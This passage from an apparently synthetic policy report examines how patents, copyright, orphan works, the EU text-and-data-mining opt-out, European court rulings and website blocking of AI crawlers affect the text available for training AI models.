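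They addressed this problem in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, since both groups had attracted similar amounts of research before anyone applied. Second, they used the fact that applications reach patent examiners more or less by chance and that some examiners are more lenient than others, so some applications were more likely to succeed regardless of the gene's value. With both methods, they found that gene patents had "no quantitatively important effect" on later research or product development (Sampat and Williams 2019, the published version).

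The patent office published both successful and unsuccessful applications, so anyone could read the sequences. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the legal right. It does not show what would have happened if firms had been unable to get patents and had kept their sequences secret.

### Patents struck down in court

In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) found that invalidating a patent increased later citations to it by 50% on average. To isolate this effect, they used the random assignment of judges at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. Because of that assignment, whether a patent survives depends partly on which judges hear the case.

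The effect varied widely around the average. Galasso and Schankerman found that patents held back later work on computers, electronics and medical devices, but they found no such effect for drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The whole effect came from large owners' patents, and small firms did the extra work after courts invalidated them.

A computer or phone usually draws on many more patents than a drug does, so the differences between fields roughly match what the theory of divided ownership predicts. However, each court decision removed one patent and left the others in place, so the 50% measures the effect of exclusivity rather than of divided ownership. The role of large owners and small firms also suggests another explanation, that small firms struggle to get licences from much larger companies. Patents that reach an appeal court are unusually valuable and contested, so the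 effect of an ordinary patent is probably smaller. Sampat and Williams point out that one patent can cite another without the citing patent's owner needing a licence, so citations are an imperfect measure of the work a patent blocks.

### Why the patent results conflict

| Right | Held by | Could a user go ahead without asking? | Effect of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology patents (Murray and Stern) | One owner per article | Often | Citations 9–17% lower |
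| Gene patents (Huang and Murray) | One or several owners per gene | Often | Citations 5% lower, and 3.5% lower again with a second owner |
| Gene patents (Sampat and Williams) | Many organisations | Often | Close to zero |
| Gene data under contract (Williams) | One company | No, for commercial users | Research and products 20–30% lower |
| Patents in appeal cases (Galasso and Schankerman) | Often large firms | Only at serious risk | Citations about a third lower |

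The largest effects appear where an owner could enforce the right and had a reason to do so. Celera's customers had to accept its terms to use the data commercially, and the patents in the appeal cases had owners who were prepared to litigate. But very few human gene patents ever reached a court, according to Sampat and Williams. In the parking-lot model, every driver pays every seller, whereas most academic scientists in the survey by Walsh and colleagues went ahead without paying because no one was collecting.

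Dividing a right among many owners can increase use when people are able to act without permission, because each owner has less to gain from looking for infringers. This contradicts the theory that scattered rights reduce use. The effect depends on the owners being unable to act together and the users being too small or too poor to be worth suing.

It remains unclear why a patent grant would reduce citations at all if scientists rarely read patents. Some may avoid citing a patented finding while continuing to use it. Huang and Murray doubt this, because they would not expect such behaviour to vary with the breadth of the patent and the number of owners. They found that only privately owned patents reduced citations, by 8 or 9%, consistent with companies enforcing their rights more aggressively. Murray and Stern found the decline mainly in articles without private-sector authors, and suggest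 that scientists already expect companies to patent their work, so the grant does not surprise them. Both explanations could be true, but neither study's data can settle the matter.

### Copyright in magazines and science books

Copyright is a closer comparison than patents for the rights in training text, and two studies use historical accidents to measure its effect. *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?* (Nagaraj 2018) studies *Baseball Digest*, an American magazine that Google Books had digitised and put online. Under the old American rules, copyright in anything published before 1964 lapsed unless the owner renewed it. The magazine's older issues had therefore entered the public domain, while later ones were still protected. Wikipedia's editors could read both but copy freely only from the older ones.

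Nagaraj found that copyright reduced reuse of the magazine's later issues and cut traffic to the affected Wikipedia pages by about 20%. The loss was in images rather than text; an editor can put a magazine's facts into new words but can't do the same with a photograph. Pages on less famous players lost more, presumably because there were fewer other sources for them. The magazine had a single publisher throughout, so the study measures the effect of exclusive rights but not of dividing them among several owners.

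Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied a wartime programme in which the US government licensed American publishers to reprint German science books without the German owners' consent. The reprints were much cheaper. To separate the effect of the licences from other wartime changes, they compared the German books with similar Swiss ones, which the programme did not cover, and citations by English-language authors with citations by others. The licences increased citations to the German books. Much of the increase came from scientists at less wealthy institutions, who could now get books their libraries had not been able to afford.

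The German owners had not been hard to find, and the obstacle had been the price. The programme therefore shows what happens when one owner's control over each book weakens, but little about the cost of dealing with many owners.

### Works whose owners cannot be found

An orphan work is a work still in copyright whose owner nobody can identify or locate. A user who needs permission can't get it, however much they offer. Orphan works are therefore the clearest case of rights preventing use that the owner might never have objected to.

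Libraries have measured the cost of searching for rights owners. In 2005, Cornell University's library told the US Copyright Office that it had spent about $50,000 of staff time on 343 old agriculture books and still could not identify the owners of more than half. A British Library study, *Seeking New Landscapes* (Stratton, 2011), examined 140 books published between 1870 and 2010. Clearing rights took an average of four hours per book, and nearly a third of the books turned out to be orphans. At that rate, half a million books would take one person about a thousand years. Even at 20 euros an hour, each book would cost 80 euros to clear. In the licensing example, a cost of 30 euros was enough to make approaching 500,000 individuals pointless.

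Google avoided this cost by scanning library books without asking the copyright owners. It began in 2004 and had scanned more than 20 million books by 2015. Authors and publishers sued. A proposed settlement would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected, but a judge rejected it in 2011, partly because he thought Congress should decide what happens to unclaimed works. In 2015 an appeals court held that scanning the books to make them searchable and show short extracts was fair use.

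As a result, people can search the full text of millions of books but read only fragments of many of them. Scattered rights kept those books from being read in full because that would have required permission, while copying them for search did not. In 2012, the European Union allowed libraries and similar institutions to put an orphan work online after a diligent search for its owner. Institutions still have to search separately for each work, which leaves most of the cost in place, and they have registered only a small number of works compared with the size of their collections.

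### Which findings carry over to training data

The evidence from orphan works applies most directly to training data. A developer who needed permission to use old books would have to search for the rights holders, as libraries do, and would often fail to find them. Where the law allows training without permission, as American developers argue it does, those searches are unnecessary, as they were for Google's search index. The effect of scattered rights on training data therefore depends first on whether the law requires permission.

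The survey of biomedical researchers suggests that scattered rights also have little effect on use when users can ignore them. Most web text is as easy to copy as a published gene sequence was to use, and a forum user is even less likely to sue than a university with a minor patent. But an AI company is a much more attractive target for a lawsuit than a laboratory scientist. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that many small owners can bring a strong claim together when a court lets them sue as a class. The informal tolerance that protected academic scientists may not protect developers for long.

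A paywall is more like a refusal to share laboratory materials than like a patent, because its operator can keep a crawler out without having to discover the copying or go to court. If the comparison holds, refusals of access should affect a corpus more than copyright alone does, however many people hold the rights.

The estimates for Celera and the appeal-court patents apply best to owners of large, distinctive collections, such as news archives and scientific journals. The size of the estimated effects does not carry over to training data, because developers can often replace one article with a similar one, unlike researchers interested in a particular gene. A 20 or 30% fall in the use of protected texts could therefore have a much smaller effect on the model. Nagaraj's results support this for text, because other writers can restate the same facts. The results also suggest that losses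 would be greater for images and for obscure subjects with few sources.

The evidence is still weakest on the effect of the number of owners. The only direct estimate is Huang and Murray's 3.5% for the second owner of a gene, from a setting where a user might deal with a handful of organisations. Nobody has measured how use changes when the number of owners grows from a handful to a million. For training data, most of the evidence that rights reduce use therefore concerns the power of individual owners.

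## How does the European opt-out from data mining work?

Scattered rights can shrink a training corpus if developers need permission to use the works in it. In the European Union they generally don't, unless a rightsholder has objected. This rule comes from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Articles 3 and 4 cover text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends or correlations. Software has to copy a text before it can analyse it, and copyright restricts copying, so without these articles, mining without permission would often infringe copyright.

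### Articles 3 and 4

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Which works | Those the miner can lawfully access | Those the miner can lawfully access |
| Can a rightsholder refuse? | No | Yes, by an express reservation |
| How long may the miner keep copies? | As long as research needs them, including to verify results, in secure storage | As long as mining needs them |

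A miner has lawful access to web pages that anyone can open and to journals it subscribes to, but not to articles it reaches by getting around a paywall. Under Article 3, a university may mine every journal it subscribes to, and a clause in the subscription contract that forbids mining has no effect. The publisher may restrict mining only to protect its servers. A research body loses this privilege if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results.

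Article 4 also lets companies mine, but only works whose rightsholders have not expressly reserved their use. This reservation is the opt-out. For material online, rightsholders must make it "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". They need no reason to opt out and don't have to offer a licence instead.

The limits on copies affect how well a dataset can be audited. The directive doesn't define when mining ends, so a developer that keeps training new models can argue that it is still mining. If a developer deletes the text promptly, auditors can't search it, although the developer could still keep a list of addresses, dates and terms. Neither article allows a miner to publish the works it has copied, so a project that wants to release its corpus needs another legal basis. In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, asks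 the European Commission to extend Article 3 so that researchers can share the datasets they mined and others can reproduce their results.

### The AI Act's copyright policy

Article 4 leaves rightsholders to discover an infringement and sue. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4. Companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the company trained the model. The Commission enforces the duty, and the Act gives individual authors no right to sue.

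A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the opt-out rules. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post on the policy blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says companies that sign the code promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other formats that standards bodies have adopted or that have been "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions. The robots.txt promise covers a company's own crawlers and any that work on its behalf, but many corpora start from an archive that somebody else crawled, sometimes years before the site's owner thought of opting out.

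### What the change of default does to costs

In the invented licensing example, 500,000 individuals each owned one work worth 2 euros to a developer, and clearing the rights cost 30 euros per owner, or 15 million euros in total. Article 4 removes that cost by letting the developer use the work of anyone who doesn't object, without identifying them. The people who object bear a cost instead. If one owner in twenty objected and each spent 3 euros' worth of time doing so, their time would be worth 75,000 euros in total.

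The default matters much less for the 500 publishers in the example, because once a publisher reserves its rights, a developer has to negotiate or leave the text out, just as under an opt-in rule.

Objecting can also cost more than 3 euros. Suppose an owner had to object in seven formats, at 3 euros each. If all 25,000 objectors persisted, they would spend 525,000 euros, still a small fraction of 15 million. But owners who valued their objection at less than 21 euros would give up, and developers would go on using their work against their wishes. A clumsy opt-out therefore lets developers keep using the text of small owners, but makes an owner's silence weaker evidence of consent.

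In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, Biga (2026) argues that an opt-in rule would give so many owners a veto that nobody could use the data effectively, which Biga calls a tragedy of the anticommons. Meta paid for the research. In the central scenario, Biga estimates that a mining exception with no opt-out would add 1.2 trillion euros to the EU's GDP by 2035. The present opt-out rule would preserve 942 billion of that compared with an opt-in regime, and letting owners refuse would forgo the remaining 258 billion.

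The difference between opt-in and opt-out depends on Biga's premise that an opt-in regime would substantially slow AI development, which is disputed. The argument about veto-holders is weaker than it looks, since most texts can replace one another. The cost of asking half a million people for permission is a much better reason to prefer an opt-out.

### How the many owners come back

Article 4 gives the right to refuse to the rightsholder of each work, but whoever runs the website controls the usual tools for refusing. If a forum's operator reserves the whole site, the corpus also loses posts by users who wouldn't have minded. If the operator does nothing, a user who objects cannot edit the site's files to opt out. One operator may decide for a million owners, which makes refusing easy, but the decision is a poor guide to what the owners want.

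A newspaper's robots.txt file doesn't cover reprints of its articles on other sites. Lawyers disagree about whether the newspaper's reservation of rights covers an article wherever a developer finds it, or only the copy on the newspaper's own pages. Even if it covers every copy, the developer's software will find no refusal on the reprint's page, and there is no register to check.

A statement that travels with the work would solve both problems, and this is where the formats begin to compete:

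| Format | What it attaches to | Who can set it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, naming crawlers | A site or part of one | The site's operator | The operator has to know each crawler's name |
| A shared training entry in robots.txt | A site or part of one | The site's operator | No use against copies elsewhere |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | A site, page or file | Whoever publishes it | Not a formal web standard |
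| Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) format | A single file, such as a photograph | The creator or publisher | Software often strips the data out |
| Terms of use in ordinary prose | A site | The site's operator | Software has to interpret them |

Early in 2026 the Commission asked companies and rightsholders which opt-out formats it should list as generally agreed. De Champris reports that seven were under discussion, that the participants disagreed at a first workshop in June, and that the Commission then postponed the second. The CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposes mandating either the CAWG format or TDMRep, which French publishers developed. De Champris objects that people can alter data embedded in a file, that platforms routinely remove it, and that it can't reliably show who owns the work. These are real defects, but robots.txt can't show who owns a work either.

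There is also some disagreement about which uses an opt-out covers. Slides from the W3C (2025), the web's main standards body, leave open whether TDMRep and the IETF's draft vocabulary have the same scope. A reservation under Article 4 can cover every kind of mining, while the IETF's draft treats training and search as separate uses. An owner who wants a site to appear in search results but not in a training corpus needs a statement that refuses training but allows search.

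The largest AI companies have recently moved toward a single signal. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour one new robots.txt entry, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted to the IETF as a draft the same day. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from the draft:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
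Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This would refuse training on everything except the press kit. An owner would no longer need to know the name of each crawler, which removes one of the burdens in the example above. At the beginning of November, none of the three companies had started to honour the signal. Many existing refusals would also no longer count. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* that the draft doesn't treat a general rule barring all bots as a refusal of training. A publisher that lets search engines in by name and shuts everyone else out would have stated no preference.

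The companies will not all treat the entry alike. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also stop Gemini, the company's chatbot, from using a site's pages to answer questions. Microsoft will stop recognising two older signals on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, writes that publishers still depend on the companies' goodwill. In the EU they depend on it only partly, because a refusal that counts as a reservation takes the work outside the exception whatever the company has promised.

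### What the courts accept as machine-readable

In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit association, over a copy it made of one of his photographs. Kneschke had offered his pictures through an agency whose website terms forbade automated downloading. In 2021 LAION downloaded a preview of the photograph so that its software could check whether the picture matched its caption. LAION was building a free dataset of nearly six billion links to images with their captions, and it kept the links whose images passed this check. Kneschke relied on the ban in the agency's terms rather than on a refusal of his own.

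In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the German version of Article 3. The judges held that comparing pictures with captions was data mining, and that building a free dataset was scientific research even though companies could use it to train commercial models. They didn't have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation under Article 4, but they were inclined to think so. They thought it would be contradictory to let developers use the exception to build software that understands language without expecting them to use such software to understand a refusal.

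The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 but took a stricter view than the lower court of what counts as a machine-readable reservation. According to the Spanish law firm Garrigues, the test is whether an automated process can detect the reservation and act on it without human interpretation. The judges were not persuaded that software available in 2021 could do this with the agency's reservation, which was written in prose, so LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as Article 3. They allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

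Both courts tied the answer to the technology of the time, and software now interprets text far better than it did in 2021. The same opt-out sentence on a website might therefore bind a developer who copies the page today but not one who copied it five years ago. Without a provenance record of the collection date, a developer can't show whether the opt-out applied.

The computation needed to read websites' terms is no longer much of an obstacle. If the terms of the 33.6 million domains in Common Crawl's June 2026 release averaged 3,000 tokens, they would total about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the length of the Olmo 3 training mixture. Reliability is the harder problem, since an error rate of 1% would misclassify 336,000 domains. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* concludes that fully automated mining needs a shared vocabulary. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns, conversely, that ordinary citizens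 cannot read a refusal expressed only in code.

Other courts have reached different results. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service, against a group of Dutch publishers. The publishers' robots.txt files named AI crawlers such as GPTBot but not the one HowardsHome used. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts treating a reservation as a declaration to people with treating it as an instruction to machines. Under the Amsterdam approach, owners would have to name miners they don't know about.

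*Third European court decision on the general purpose TDM exception is out* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) describes a Hungarian case in which a scraper argued that a website had consented to copying by not blocking the scraper's bots. The appeal court in Budapest treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining under Article 4. On that reading, a miner doesn't need to infer consent from a website's silence, because Article 4 already allows mining when the rightsholder hasn't opted out.

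### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice, unlike these courts, can settle the meaning of the directive for the whole EU. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google (C-250/25), came from another Hungarian court. Like Company runs news portals funded by advertising and says that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes Like Company's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool with exact measurements that were not in the article.

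On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion, which the judges often follow but don't have to. The Hungarian court had asked two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges to reject the training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The company was also relying on the press publishers' right, which covers only online uses, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use.

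He nevertheless answered them. Training involves copying the works, so a developer needs either permission or an exception, and Szpunar concluded that the exception in Article 4 generally applies. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, had argued for this reading in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025). Training is automated, it analyses digital text, and it produces information, both in the model's parameters and in its later output. The AI Act's copyright-policy duty would also make little sense if the opt-out did not apply to AI developers.

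The contrary argument starts from the three-step test in international law, which requires that an exception be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal sale of the work, and not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the mining exceptions must also meet this test. A model whose output competes with the works it learned from might fail it. Hacker accepts that a narrow reading is possible but would deal with the competition through payment. Szpunar considered each step and found no reason to read Article 4 more narrowly.

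Even on Szpunar's view, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical barriers. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to reserve rights, and also Google-Extended, the name a site can use to refuse training for Gemini. Site terms may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them, which is closer to the Hamburg appeal court's test than to the Amsterdam result. He suggests that owners use the summary of training content required by the AI Act to check whether developers respect a reservation. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a case the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies within it and that the mining exception did not cover them.

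The opinion should carry less weight on training than on chatbots. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases. If the judges take his advice, they will not rule on training at all. The question could return, since Hungarian courts have referred two more generative AI cases, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026). The judges began deliberating on the day of the opinion, with no date set for a judgment, and the case was still before them in mid-November. Mondaq's *First Ever CJEU Case on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) forecast a ruling no earlier than 2027.

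Szpunar would hold Google liable for the chatbot's answers only if the chatbot accessed an article unlawfully, for instance by getting past a paywall, or if its answer keeps so much of the article's recognisable wording that a reader no longer needs the original. The facts in an article remain free to use. He rejects Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online without a paywall has implicitly licensed a chatbot to reuse them. A publisher who does not opt out therefore allows a developer to train on an article but not to give readers a close substitute for it.

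### Proposals to change the rule

Legislators are considering changing the rule that the judges are interpreting. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament backed a report that calls for a European register of every copyrighted work used in training, with a note of whether the artist has opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The vote does not change the law, because only the Commission can propose such legislation.

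A register of works would help freelancers who can't edit a newspaper's robots.txt, and it could cover copies on other sites. It would also give auditors something to search. But a full register would be very large, since Olmo 3's web text had 9.7 billion documents after cleaning and copyright probably protects most of them. Forum posts and most articles don't have standard numbers as books do, so software would have to recognise their text. Somebody would also have to settle competing claims to the same work. Creative Commons proposes a smaller register that lists only opt-outs, along with a common standard for expressing them. That is more practical because most owners will never object, but auditors couldn't use it to find out what a developer had used.

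The Commission held its own consultation from 29 September to 3 November 2026, the day of Szpunar's opinion. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* lists AI among its four subjects, along with live-event piracy, musicians' pay and research. Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the Commission is considering "targeted changes" to copyright law.

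Rightsholders mainly want consent and payment. Press publishers complain, in Szpunar's summary of their case, that AI companies take their articles without authorisation or compensation and then offer readers summaries in place of them. In July 2025 a broad coalition of European authors', performers' and publishers' organisations rejected the code of practice as inadequate. Hacker sets out three ways to meet such demands:

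- Require consent from every rightsholder before commercial training.
- Require it only for general-purpose models and some other uses, and keep the opt-out for valuable ones such as medical AI.
- Leave the exception in place and make developers pay a royalty or levy to collecting societies.

He prefers the levy. The first option would again mean spending 15 million euros on searches, as in the licensing example, and losing the individuals' works. A levy avoids the search for consent, but someone still has to decide how to divide the money among unidentified owners.

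Biga opposes any such change to the default. He argues that developers have already invested relying on the present rule, and that compulsory fees now could stunt the industry that might later pay creators. He does want clear, standardised, machine-readable reservations. The CCIA also wants standards, but from international bodies such as the IETF rather than from the Commission, and de Champris complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of its workshops. Creative Commons complains that AI companies don't respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It would support a levy that funds open information generally, but not a new right for each owner to be paid.

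Legal scholars are more cautious about both licensing and the opinion. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) warn that a rash judgment could push Europe into a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators are still not asked for consent or given a fair share of the revenue. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. If a small publisher depends on Google for its readers, a valid reservation may keep its articles out of a training corpus without bringing it any money.

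## Which websites block AI crawlers, and what text is left?

A website operator can refuse an AI crawler with two lines in robots.txt, so the effect on training data depends on which operators do this. Longpre and colleagues made the first large measurement in their 2024 audit of 14,000 domains. They picked the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of three corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which came to about 3,950 domains because the lists overlapped. They added 10,000 domains drawn at random from the 10 million that appear in all three corpora. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, to get monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of use from 2016 to April 2024.

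A token counts as restricted here if its domain closed the whole site to a crawler from at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. The restricted share of each corpus rose from about 1% of tokens in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google published names that a site could use to refuse AI training.

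Large sites refused crawlers far more often than small ones. About 38% of the top 100 domains had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 26.5% of the top 2,000 and 3.4% of the random sample. This counts against the claim that scattered ownership removes text from corpora, because most of the refusals that mattered came from a few thousand large sites, and a developer could contact most of them. Many of these sites were publishers with a commercial reason to withhold their text. Some owners of small sites may have objected without knowing how to say so.

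Restrictions also varied by developer. Operators of C4's largest domains had closed 25.9% of the tokens there to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic, 9.8% to Google's AI products and 4.1% to Meta. Longpre and colleagues suggest that operators often didn't know the names of the less famous crawlers, which could leave their developers with access to more of the web.

Sites' terms of use were much stricter than their robots.txt files. Terms that forbade crawling or AI use covered 43 to 53% of the tokens in the three corpora, with wide margins of error. The terms and the files often contradicted each other. Many sites forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file, while others had a restrictive file and no terms. How much text is left therefore depends heavily on whether terms written in prose count as a refusal, which European courts have not settled.

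### How many sites refuse now

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million websites that Chrome users visited most. In September 2025, 10.6% of these sites disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. The share was over 14% for news and entertainment sites and 4% for shops, whose owners want as many visitors as possible.

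A small change in method can greatly change estimates of how many sites block AI crawlers. AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) reports a census of the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026. The servers of 715 sites refused requests for robots.txt. AnswerIndex first counted these sites as blocking every AI crawler and published a blocking rate of 25.2% for GPTBot. Four days later, it corrected the rate to 16.8% because the robots.txt standard lets a crawler treat a file it can't get as imposing no restrictions.

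The arithmetic is simple. About 1,070 sites had a file that refused GPTBot, and there are three ways to treat the other 715:

| Treatment of the 715 sites | Calculation | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as refusing | 1,785 of 7,083 | 25.2% |
| Leave them out | 1,070 of 6,368 | 16.8% |
| Count them as allowing | 1,070 of 7,083 | 15.1% |

The corrected figure is the better measure of the rules operators have written in robots.txt. It may be a worse measure of what a crawler can collect, because a server that refuses requests for robots.txt may also refuse requests for articles. The sites that began refusing the file in the six days before the census include the medical publisher BMJ and the French newspaper Les Echos. However, a firewall might block an unfamiliar research tool and still admit GPTBot.

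Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, published *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* in September 2026. It gives a much higher figure, with nearly 40% of top sites closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Some of the difference may arise because a count of sites that block any AI crawler can't be lower than a count of sites that block GPTBot alone.

The choice of sites matters even more than the treatment of errors. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* covers 569 software and financial services startups backed by the investor Y Combinator. In October 2026, only 3.2% of them blocked any AI training crawler, and 82% didn't mention any AI crawler. The researchers work for a company that sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they set their rules before collecting the data. The result is also plausible because a startup's website is mostly marketing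 and is meant to be found.

Four of the studies give a figure for GPTBot, which allows a rough comparison:

| Sites | Date | Share refusing GPTBot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | September 2025 | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top 10,000 | November 2026 | 16.8% | AnswerIndex |
| Top 100,000 | September 2025 | 13.4% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top million | September 2025 | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
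| Startups | October 2026 | 1.9% | *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* |
| News outlets | September 2025 | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | 52.5% | *Is Misinformation More Open?* |
| Misinformation sites | May 2025 | 4.8% | *Is Misinformation More Open?* |

In the table, popular sites and news sites refuse AI crawlers most often. The studies used different lists of sites and different denominators, so the table can't show whether refusals rose between 2025 and 2026.

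Operators also refuse training crawlers more often than search crawlers. In AnswerIndex's census, between 14.3% and 17.8% of sites refused each training crawler, but only 6.7% refused OpenAI's search crawler. Most operators who refuse training apparently still want to appear in AI search results.

### From naming crawlers to blocking by default

Between 2023 and 2025, news sites added many more crawlers to their lists. *Is Misinformation More Open?*, presented at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026, traces this through archived copies of robots.txt files. These are the shares of reputable news sites that refused each crawler:

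| Crawler | September 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 16.3% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 4.8% | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Not in the top ten | 6.5% | 42.2% |

The number of sites blocking GPTBot levelled off within a year. After that, growth in blocking came mostly from sites adding other companies' crawlers to their block lists. Longpre and colleagues had forecast that another 7 to 11% of the tokens from the largest domains would become restricted by April 2025. The figures for news sites suggest that by then few more of them were blocking OpenAI, while the number blocking Anthropic was catching up.

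Keeping a list of blocked bots up to date is a lot of work. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, follows more than 2,000 related to AI, and most English-language news publishers name only a fraction of them. Some publishers now disallow every bot and then list the ones they accept. Deck reports that Dow Jones made this change in May 2026 for all its consumer news sites, including *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* allows more than 60 bots, including search engines and three operated by OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the parent company. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports the same practice at Reuters and Time.

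Known Agents found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers, or about 20 sites, now disallow all bots by default. Many of these sites belong to News Corp, the owner of Dow Jones. The practice could still have a disproportionate effect because the sites include Reuters and several national newspapers. A site that allows only a list of accepted bots also shuts out new crawlers from the first day, whereas one that blocks crawlers by name leaves a new crawler free to collect everything until someone notices it.

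Dow Jones describes the change as a signal that companies must negotiate for access. Some publishers also want to reduce the load on their servers. Bots made about 34% of page views in a sample of more than 5,000 sites over 90 days. Neither the desire for payment nor the concern about server load depends on how many people own the text. A general ban won't count as a refusal under the new shared training signal, so these publishers will need a separate entry for it.

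### Reputable news and misinformation

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which could lower the quality of the text left for training. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets for accuracy and political leaning. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023.

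Many misinformation sites have no robots.txt file, so they set no limits on crawlers. When every working site is counted, the shares become about 58% and 7%. Popularity explains part of the gap, since popular sites in the two groups behaved more alike. But ten of the 14 reachable misinformation sites among the web's 10,000 most popular sites put no limit on AI crawlers.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same ratings on a similar set of outlets and found the same pattern. In their study, 55.4% of the outlets with high factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed accuracy and 3.7% of those with low accuracy. The agreement is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent because both rely on one organisation's judgements, which mostly cover English-language media.

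Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted 15,200 sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Sites that both sides shared refused GPTBot more often (18.5%) than sites that mostly one side shared (about 7%). In September 2022, before the surge in blocking AI crawlers, the two groups had refused Common Crawl at nearly the same rate. A one-sided audience is a poor sign of low quality, because the left-leaning sites probably include universities and research news. The word pairs most typical of those sites include "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH" (the US National Institutes of Health).

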